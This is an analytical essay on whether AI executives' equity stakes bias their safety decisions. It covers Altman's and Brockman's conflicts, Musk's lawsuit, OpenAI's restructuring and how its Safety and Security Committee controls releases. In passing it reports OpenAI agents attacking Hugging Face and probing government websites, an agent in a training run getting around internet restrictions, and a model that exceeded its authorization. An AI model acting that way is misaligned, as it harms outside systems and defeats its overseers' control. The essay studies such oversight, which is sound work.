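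Warning people about their own bias also achieves little. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that litigants who had learned about self-serving bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. It worked much better when the researchers told some business students, in the same motorcycle case, that litigants often overlook problems with their own side, and asked the students to list their side's weaknesses.

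| | No instruction (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The difference in settlements is nine failures compared with one, so the exact percentages mean little. As part of the instruction, plaintiffs were also told that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants were told that judges often award more than defendants expect. Some students may have adjusted their predictions because of that hint rather than because they had thought about the weaknesses. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned a larger group, 468 students from 12 American law schools, to one side of an injury case. Correcting for bias improved the students' predictions of what a court would do, but not their judgments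 of what was fair.

If that pattern holds more widely, asking executives to argue against a release might improve their forecasts of how a model will behave without changing how much risk they consider acceptable.

The timing of accountability also matters. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgments to others, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, but before they answered, had no effect. A board that asks executives for an explanation after they have read the test results may therefore get a better defense of their decision without improving the decision itself.

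### What carries over to AI executives

A founder reading safety test results already knows about their shares and cannot forget them, so they are like the litigants who knew their side before they read the case file. Outside evaluators can come closer to the litigants who learned their side afterward if they record their findings before they hear which release or contract depends on the result. Evidence about advanced AI is also complicated and open to interpretation, and in the experiments, evidence like that allowed more bias. Executives who give interviews and meet investors argue for an assigned side much as the debaters did, but for years.

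Expertise partly protects against motivated reasoning. More experienced and more successful debaters were less biased about facts, but just as overconfident in their side. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people form beliefs about risk, notes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning* that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning even when they think slowly and carefully. Experts may also be better at building the justification that Kunda says people need.

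Public accountability could either reduce or increase the effect of a financial stake on what executives believe. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people's judgments drift towards the preferences of those they answer to, if they know those preferences. AI executives answer to regulators and the public, but also to shareholders who plainly want growth. Accountability would probably help most if executives had to defend their reading of the evidence to someone whose opinion they could not predict.

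The main difficulty in applying experimental findings to AI companies is the size of the stakes. In the E-Settle experiment, agents whose pay depended on the price could earn at most about $18 from the sale, whereas each Anthropic founder holds shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. No experiment has randomly assigned stakes worth billions of dollars and measured the effect on people's beliefs.

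A 2007 study by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues examined a stake a little closer to a life-changing one. Some squatters received legal ownership of their land and others did not, for reasons that had little to do with the squatters themselves. The new owners came to view markets more favorably. However, owning land also changed their daily lives, so they may have learned something about markets from experience.

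Executives also had far more time than people in an experiment to form their beliefs, and more chances to find out they were wrong. Frequent, clear feedback should help correct their beliefs, for instance when a company predicts a model's test scores and then sees them. But Babcock and colleagues doubt that even experienced lawyers learn much from losing in court, since they can blame the judge. A company that releases a model with a 3% chance of causing a disaster will usually avoid one, and its executives may take that as proof that they were right to ignore the warnings.

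The better-controlled experiments suggest that bias shifts beliefs moderately, which matters most when a decision is close. In the earlier worked example, a founder with no personal losses beyond the shares breaks even at a risk of about 5%. If the founder's unbiased estimate would be 6% and wishful thinking lowers it by a quarter, to 4.5%, the founder releases the model. If the unbiased estimate would be 20%, the same bias lowers it to 15% and the founder still holds the model back. But a company that makes many close decisions would make most of its mistakes by releasing models it should have held back.

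## Whether executives' conduct follows their stakes

If executives' shares drive their decisions, those with large holdings should act differently from colleagues without them, and an executive's stance should shift when their holding changes. OpenAI is a good place to check this because Greg Brockman has a stake worth nearly $30 billion and Sam Altman has no direct equity, yet they run the same company, can see the same test results and face the same competitors.

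### Altman's outside investments

Altman owns shares in hundreds of startups, so the financial explanation predicts that he will steer OpenAI's money and contracts towards companies he partly owns. It makes a much weaker prediction about how fast he will want to release models.

The best-documented case is Helion, a nuclear fusion startup. Altman has been a shareholder since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021, and a sizable part of his wealth is in the company, according to Mint. Helion had missed its end-of-2024 target for producing more electricity than its machine consumed, and by early 2026 it was running short of cash. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million, half of a planned $1 billion round, at a valuation of about $35 billion. Investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion in January 2025, so the deal would have multiplied the paper value of his existing shares by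 about six.

OpenAI had recused Altman from its decisions about Helion. But he had made the proposal himself, and the employees who assessed it knew he would profit from it. Some avoided the Slack channel for discussing it because they worried that their messages might end up in court. Recusal keeps an executive from making a decision, but the people who make it still work for him and know what he wants.

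OpenAI refused to invest in Helion after staff doubted the technology and saw no immediate benefit to the company. It did sign a contract giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion cited the contract in talks with investors. By April, Helion was aiming for a smaller funding round at a valuation of $15 billion, nearly three times its January 2025 valuation.

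A chief executive with no shares in Helion might also have wanted the electricity, since AI companies need a lot of it and Microsoft had already agreed to buy some of Helion's. It is harder to explain the proposed investment by the need for electricity, or Altman's request that the Japanese investment company SoftBank put money into Helion. SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI at the time, so it had an obvious reason to keep Altman happy, though it may also have liked Helion on its merits.

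In the summer of 2025, Altman proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker that could help build data centers in orbit. Hydrazine, his family's investment office, owned shares in Stoke. The talks had stalled by December, and in February he called data centers in space "ridiculous", though Mint's sources said he was still interested in a launch agreement.

Rivalry or ambition, as well as money, may partly explain Altman's interest in Stoke, which competes with Elon Musk's SpaceX. Altman and Musk are personal rivals. OpenAI also invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that Altman helped found and that competes with Musk's company Neuralink. Altman sits on Merge's board but owns no equity in it, according to his spokesperson. If that is right, he has promoted a challenger to Musk without expecting to profit from its shares.

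Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) reports that after briefly dismissing Altman in 2023, OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest rules but never published the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Helion refusal shows that the rules work or only that the deal was unattractive.

### What Altman says about money

Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission first even after it went public. Asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the share price dropped, he answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He also said that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. The magazine recorded the interview on 11 September 2026 and published it on 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

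He risked little money by making this promise, because OpenAI had no listed shares that could fall in price, and he would have owned almost none of them. The promise will become evidence about his priorities if OpenAI lists its shares and then gives up profit for safety. Telling investors in advance that profit comes second also gives them less reason to complain later, so even a company that cared only about profit might say it.

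His remarks about his own motives are less flattering and therefore more useful. He said that he used to be very motivated by money but no longer wanted more things. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted to do the most interesting and impactful work in the world and leave a mark. If this is accurate, an executive can have strong reasons to hurry without owning any shares.

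Altman also called turning down equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing", because, he said, most people don't think about the world that way. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reported that at the New York Times DealBook Summit later that autumn, Brockman said he had advised Altman to take the equity, and Altman replied, "I should have listened to Greg."

Celebrity Net Worth, a website that estimates famous people's fortunes, noticed in May that a leaked list of OpenAI's shareholders gave Altman's stake as "TBD" (to be determined). It predicted that the board would award him a huge grant of shares once Musk's lawsuit was over. The trial ended that month, but by the DealBook Summit Altman was still describing the equity as something he had missed. The board could still award him a grant before any stock market listing, and his public regret would make it easier to justify.

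### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit produced the most direct evidence of what an AI executive privately thought about money. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching its charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning it into a business, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought new leadership at OpenAI and $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*.

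The trial began on 28 April 2026. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury found that any harm to Musk had come before the cutoff dates for his different claims, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts between August 2021 and August 2022.

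The jury therefore didn't decide whether Brockman and Altman betrayed a charity for money. Musk said the case was decided on timing and that he would appeal. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival AI business.

### Brockman's diary

Brockman had kept a private journal, which the court made him discuss. In one entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) dates the entry to 2017, while Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives August 2018. The earlier year is more likely, because Brockman was then weighing whether to let Musk control OpenAI or "get out from Elon", and Musk left in February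 2018.

The entry shows that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while he considered what kind of organization OpenAI should become. The option he chose could make him a billionaire, but it would also let OpenAI raise billions of dollars for computers and keep Musk from taking over, so someone who cared nothing for money could have chosen it too. The diary doesn't show what he would have chosen if these reasons had conflicted.

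In court, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman why he had not given the other $29 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit once he had the billion he wanted. Brockman, who had put none of his own money into OpenAI, said he had asked Altman how to donate and Altman had said he would get back to him. Molo also showed a 2015 email in which Brockman told a potential donor that he would give $100,000 himself, which he never did. Failing to make a gift is weak evidence about a much larger decision, but it counts slightly against the claim that money was secondary.

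The entry that casts the most doubt on Brockman's honesty is from 6 November 2017. He wrote that the founders "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A B-corp here means a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also wrote that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer extracts from Brockman's journal and gave them a more innocent reading. Musk had asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, to commit to the nonprofit on his terms. OpenAI says that Brockman was explaining to himself why he should refuse, because accepting and then changing course would be deceitful, and that the founders never accepted. The same notes say that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk, which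 someone planning a fraud would have little reason to write in a private journal.

But in January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case before trial. Her order, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, refers to assurances about the nonprofit structure that Altman and Brockman gave Shivon Zilis, then Musk's contact at OpenAI. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive. At that stage a judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably believe the accuser, so she did not find that Brockman had lied.

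If Musk's reading is right, the notes are evidence of lying rather than motivated reasoning. However, the alleged lie was about OpenAI's legal structure, not AI risk. Nothing in the published entries suggests that Brockman privately thought a model was dangerous and released it anyway.

Brockman's other holdings raised the same problem as Altman's. He owned shares in the chip company Cerebras while OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on its chips, and he had argued that OpenAI should acquire or merge with the company. He testified that he had told colleagues about the shares but not Musk, who was "sometimes hard to get a hold of". He also had stakes in Helion and in CoreWeave, which had made a deal with OpenAI. In 2017 Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, in Altman's family office. The head of Musk's family office warned that this would give Brockman "a greater allegiance to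 Sam".

### Testimony about a safety review

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about an episode that did concern deployment. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, so she has a conflict of interest too, although she spoke under penalty of perjury. If she is right, Altman's statement would have removed an obstacle to releasing the model. He had no direct equity in the company, so competition, ambition or impatience would explain the statement better than shares would.

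### Musk's change of position

Musk's own record is a clearer example of a position changing with a financial stake. In September 2017 he discussed turning OpenAI into a B-corp or an ordinary company that would remain "essentially philanthropic", according to call notes OpenAI published. OpenAI says he wanted majority ownership and full control, and hoped to raise $80 billion for a city on Mars. He left after the founders refused him control, started a competing AI company in 2023, and then sued OpenAI for becoming a for-profit.

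OpenAI chose which notes to publish while defending itself against Musk. He can also say that he objected to how the founders adopted a for-profit structure and to the fortunes they made, rather than to the structure itself. Even so, he was open to a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to own most of it and attacked one after becoming its competitor.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also took several steps in 2026 that delayed income. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September.

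On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

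These decisions are inconsistent with a crude version of the financial explanation, in which executives always choose speed, but consistent with a more careful one. In the earlier worked example, a founder who cares only about the value of their shares still holds a model back if the risk of a disaster that destroys the company is above about 5%. A pause shows that the company thought the risk had passed its threshold, but not whether that threshold was selfishly high or responsibly low.

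The incidents also made it riskier for OpenAI to continue. Politicians from both parties had responded with alarm to reports of AI agents hacking outside systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Hits The Brakes On 2026 IPO As Altman Sounds Safety Alarm* (2026). A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack began in September. A second serious attack would have been much harder to defend in court because OpenAI already knew what its agents could do. Many customers would also refuse to give an agent access to their systems if it ignored limits. A careful profit-seeking company might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too, especially since it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

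The August pause is the weakest evidence of concern for others, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, since the failures happened in OpenAI's own tests and outsiders would not have known about them. A long delay over a danger that fell almost entirely on other people, and that nobody outside the company had noticed, would be stronger evidence still.

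### The postponed listing

Altman told Fortune in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of the safety work OpenAI had to do. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* quotes him as saying, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026). In the same interview, he said it was "unacceptable" to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

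OpenAI had other reasons to delay its listing before Altman cited safety in September, which makes the decision less impressive despite its apparent expense. In April, Business Today reported that the listing might not happen in 2026 because OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had flagged financial risks. When the company filed confidentially in June, it said that a listing might "be a while" because some things were easier to do as a private company. In August, Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She also said that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility.

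He may have meant it, but by then he was mainly ruling out a listing earlier than planned, and OpenAI did not need the money soon. Investors' valuation of the company still rose without a listing, from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion by November, according to HotNews' *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman* (2026). At that valuation, Brockman's stake would be worth about $44 billion if new shares have not reduced his percentage. The main thing he and OpenAI's employees gave up was the chance to sell their shares easily.

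Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic does not clearly support the financial explanation. Leaders of both companies warned about AI in September. Anthropic, whose chief executive holds nearly $20 billion of its shares, still listed in November, while OpenAI, whose chief executive has no direct equity, waited. But Brockman's stake in OpenAI is larger than any Anthropic founder's stake in Anthropic. Given Anthropic's spending commitments, its need for cash explains the difference at least as well.

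### Zuckerberg and Meta

Mark Zuckerberg's large stake in Meta could explain his doubts about a joint slowdown, but Meta's position behind the leading companies could explain them equally well. Anyone running Meta would need to catch up, whatever their stake.

Meta's delay of one of its models over safety is consistent with his view. Meta chose when to stop and when to start again, whereas under an industry agreement its competitors and perhaps a government would have a say. An executive could sincerely believe that each company should judge its own models, or could prefer to keep control.

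### Employees who spoke up

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter calling for an international framework. Many of them presumably own shares or options, so a stake in an AI company doesn't make everyone dismiss the danger. But Anthropic alone has about four times as many employees as the letter has signatories, so most people in the industry did not sign. Some of them may have agreed with the letter but feared for their jobs or thought it pointless.

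Signing was also less risky than it looks. The signatories asked for a framework that would bind everyone, and a joint slowdown could leave the leading companies as profitable as before. An employee who cared only about the value of their options might have accepted that. Signatories faced more risk from annoying their employer than from a fall in the share price, and that risk was probably small because so many people signed.

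People who put their own shares at risk provide stronger evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize it and threatened to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he had good reason to expect to lose his equity. The New York Times reported that June that it was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. He appears to have kept it, because OpenAI said after journalists publicized the agreement that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

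Jacob Coxon did give up his unvested Anthropic shares, although their value is harder to estimate. Both men had a clear financial reason to keep quiet but spoke out anyway, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated their fears for money, though they could still be mistaken.

Their cases are also weak evidence about their former colleagues. In the experiments on motivated reasoning, a stake or an assigned side shifted people's average beliefs, but individuals still varied a lot. If shares made a company's researchers somewhat less worried on average, a few would still be worried enough to leave. Those few become well known, while a researcher whose concern faded slowly as their shares vested gets no press coverage.

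### What surveys could add

Surveys avoid some of this problem because they also reach people who neither resign nor sign letters. In a 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

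Those figures combine university and company researchers, so they don't measure the effect of a financial stake. They do show that researchers across the field disagree widely, including those who will never own shares in an AI laboratory. An industry executive who opposes a slowdown therefore holds a view that many independent researchers share.

A difference between company researchers' and academics' views could still have several explanations. Suppose that 30% of company researchers and 50% of academics wanted slower progress. Owning shares could explain the gap, but people who favor speed may also be more likely to join companies. Company staff also see unreleased models and internal safety tests, which could give them good reasons to be more or less worried. University researchers have interests of their own, since many depend on grants and cannot afford to train the largest models.

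A better survey would follow the same people as their holdings changed, and compare staff with similar jobs and access but different amounts of equity. New information could explain a drop in concern soon after people joined, but it would not easily explain a drop that tracked the size of their holdings.

### Which cases separate the explanations

The evidence links executives' personal holdings more closely to side deals than to decisions about the pace of AI. Altman's proposal for Helion would have benefited him directly, while its benefit to OpenAI was doubtful, as one would expect if a conflict of interest had influenced him. The pauses and the postponed listing could be explained by greed, conscience, fear of lawsuits or ordinary commercial caution.

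| Case | Does it help separate the explanations? | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's Helion proposal | Yes, it favors personal financial interest | He may sincerely believe in fusion |
| Merge Labs investment | Somewhat, it favors rivalry or ambition over shares | His lack of equity rests on a spokesperson's word |
| Murati's account of the safety review | Yes, if true, it favors pressures other than direct equity | She runs a competitor |
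| Brockman's diary | Only a little, because it shows a wish for wealth but not its influence | The for-profit also met OpenAI's need for capital |
| Musk's change of position | Somewhat, it favors self-interest | OpenAI selected the notes |
| OpenAI's August pause | No | The attack was already public |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A little, it favors concern about harm | An unreliable agent is also a bad product |
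| Postponed listing | No | Plans already pointed to 2027 |
| Zuckerberg's opposition to a joint slowdown | No | Meta was trying to catch up |
| Employees' letter | A little, it counts against a uniform effect of shares | A joint slowdown might not reduce profits |
| Kokotajlo and Coxon | Yes, for their own sincerity | They may be unlike those who stayed |

Altman may eventually provide a better test, because he has put many of his views on speed, safety and the share price on record while holding no direct equity. If OpenAI's board grants him a large stake before the company lists, observers could compare his later statements and actions with that record. A shift towards speed would not prove that the shares caused it, because the listing would also bring new pressures. Brockman, who already has a large stake, could serve as a rough control, since he would face the same listing without a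 comparable new grant.

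## How nonprofit control of OpenAI is meant to work

In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit that Altman, Brockman, Musk and others had founded in 2015. Under the rules it announced then, only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the company at any time (OpenAI, 2019). Only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, which was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

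The argument for putting a charity in charge is that it can refuse profitable actions that an ordinary board could not. Shareholders elect an ordinary company's directors and can replace or even sue them for openly giving up profit for another purpose. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purpose. In the earlier worked example, a release with a 3% chance of disaster was a good bet for the founder but a terrible one for society. A charity's board would struggle to justify approving that release, which a board answering to shareholders would find hard to refuse.

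OpenAI's first investors signed contracts that opened with large purple boxes. The investors agreed that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". In the charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that it would not license a technology if doing so was "contrary to the mission".

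### The profit cap

OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computers, and a charity cannot sell shares in itself. The for-profit company could raise the money by offering investors a limited return. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, the return on a $10 million investment would be capped at $1 billion. If that investment would otherwise have paid $5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion.

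OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft's cap is uncertain. OpenAI declined to disclose it to Fortune in 2019, but Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* puts it at 100 times the initial investment.

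A cap also makes some gambles less attractive to investors. Suppose the $10 million stake is now worth $100 million, and the company is considering a risky step with a 10% chance of raising the stake's value to $10 billion and a 90% chance of wiping it out. Without a cap, the expected value of the gamble is $1 billion, ten times what the investor already has. With the cap, the investor can receive at most $1 billion, so the expected value is $100 million. That is no more than the stake is already worth, so the investor has no financial reason to take the risk.

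But a cap doesn't discourage gambles whose best outcome falls below it, and a 100-fold cap allows many of those. It also gives the nonprofit an incentive to gamble, because the nonprofit would collect the other $9 billion if the gamble succeeded. The design therefore still relied on directors who cared more about the mission than about the nonprofit's income.

### What replaced the cap

OpenAI created the profit cap because it needed money, and later dropped it for the same reason. According to Business Standard, investors provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a business with ordinary, uncapped shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the change as a way to raise capital and attract and keep staff. Two months after the conversion, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

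OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. On 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own the same kind of stock, with no limit on its value.

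The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It receives these shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price exceeds that target. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time of the change, so with the same number of shares it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in late 2040. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant", but Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that this does not say how much it is.

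Whether the charity gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion between them.

| OpenAI's eventual value | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
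| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any shares from the warrant |

The $1 trillion is hypothetical, because OpenAI has not published the total of its caps, and the table leaves out new shares that would reduce the Foundation's percentage. The table still shows that the old arrangement gave the public most of the money if AGI made OpenAI enormously rich, which was the outcome the cap was for. The charity gets much more under the new arrangement if OpenAI is only a very successful company. Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

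### A charity that gains from growth

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, regards the Foundation's shares as a strength. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have for charitable work. The Foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI.

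But the same shares make it expensive for the Foundation to stop the company from doing something profitable. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and halting a release lowered that by 5%, a Foundation with a 26% stake would lose $13 billion, more than half of its initial commitment. Its directors would not lose that money personally, which puts them in a better position than a founder. But as with the Anthropic founders' pledges, they may still care a great deal about what the money would have paid for.

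The Foundation could largely remove this conflict by selling its shares, because it controls OpenAI through a separate kind of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an article written with Orson Aguilar for a coalition of nonprofits and unions, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. Only the warrant would then give it a financial reason to want a higher share price. However, the Foundation would lose the future growth that Taylor is counting on, and a stake worth close to $200 billion would take a long time to sell.

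### What the Class N share controls

Most of the details are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although the memorandum uses "sole" only for the power to appoint. Even if someone else could dismiss a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

| Decision | Who makes it | The Foundation's power |
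| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing the company's directors | Foundation | Decides alone |
| Changing the company's mission | Company | Must approve in writing |
| Selling the company or a material part of its assets | Company | Must approve in writing |
| Creating other shares that can vote on directors | Company | Must approve in writing, with some exceptions |
| Giving up the Class N share | Foundation | Decides for itself |
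| Releasing a model | Chief executive or a delegate | Its safety committee can require changes or halt the release |
| Setting prices or hiring staff | Company | No direct say, but it can replace the directors |

The Foundation's right to give up its Class N share is the weakest point in this arrangement, because the Foundation could agree to give up control. As partial protection, the memorandum requires the Foundation to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense, but cannot veto it under the notice requirement. An attorney general who disagreed could have as little as three weeks to persuade OpenAI or prepare to go to court.

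### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization because states supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, here "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the plan for a year. She then agreed not to object, on conditions that closely match California's, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

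Under both agreements, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the balancing PBC directors ordinarily do. It also comes closest to what the designers promised in 2019, because a director who votes against a dangerous but profitable release is doing what the company's own charter requires.

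However, the rule applies only to safety and security, and the company's charter does not define those terms, as Bracy notes. Suppose engineers find a training method that makes a model cheaper and more capable but also makes its reasoning harder to monitor. The board must ignore the savings if it treats this as a safety issue, but may weigh them if it treats it as a product decision. The outcome therefore largely depends on how directors classify the decision, and their classification can itself be self-serving.

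A director who follows the rule may still favor speed. The mission is to make AGI benefit everyone, so a director could sincerely argue that an early release would bring cures to patients sooner or keep a careless competitor from taking the lead. The share price can still influence which of those arguments directors find convincing, even though the rule prevents them from citing it.

California also obtained commitments that make the company easier to supervise. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, although the board itself decides who qualifies. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

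### Overlapping boards

That training is necessary because most of the Foundation's directors also run the company they are supposed to control. OpenAI says it arranged this "to avoid fragmented governance". The Foundation's board had eight members in June 2026, including Altman, and added two in July and another in September. If nobody has left since, nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board, so they review their own decisions when the Foundation reviews the company's.

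Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, is also concerned about the directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. A customer may want the next model soon, even if it doesn't want its supplier to be reckless.

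Two directors sit only on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter chairs its Safety and Security Committee, and both agreements require the chair to stay off the company's board. He can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, and he is a non-voting observer of the company's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit that studies the same problem. He also advises the US government's AI testing center. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

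Christiano was appointed about a month before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. His appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors, including Kolter. California's memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. On that reading, one of the directors who sat on both boards should have left the company's board. Appointing a newcomer instead left the number of directors on both boards unchanged. Because two directors cannot outvote nine, Kolter and Christiano have influence mainly through the committee.

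### The Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September, when the board gave it authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models.

The Safety and Security Committee is now a committee of the Foundation, and a contract with the company gives it what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety standards. OpenAI has not published the contract but must give the attorney general a copy.

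The power to overrule those standards matters because the company can change them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document that sets them, allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and remain more careful than the competitor. Competition can still lower the standard, but the committee can insist on keeping the old one.

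### One release, step by step

The framework covers what it calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose OpenAI has built a model that can break into reasonably well-protected computer systems by itself. Under the April 2025 version, the decision to release it would go as follows:

1. Staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group concludes that the model has reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI may not release it without strong safeguards.
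2. Staff write a second report on how criminals could misuse the model, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. In this case, filters block most requests for help with hacking, but skilled users still get past them on one attempt in 50.
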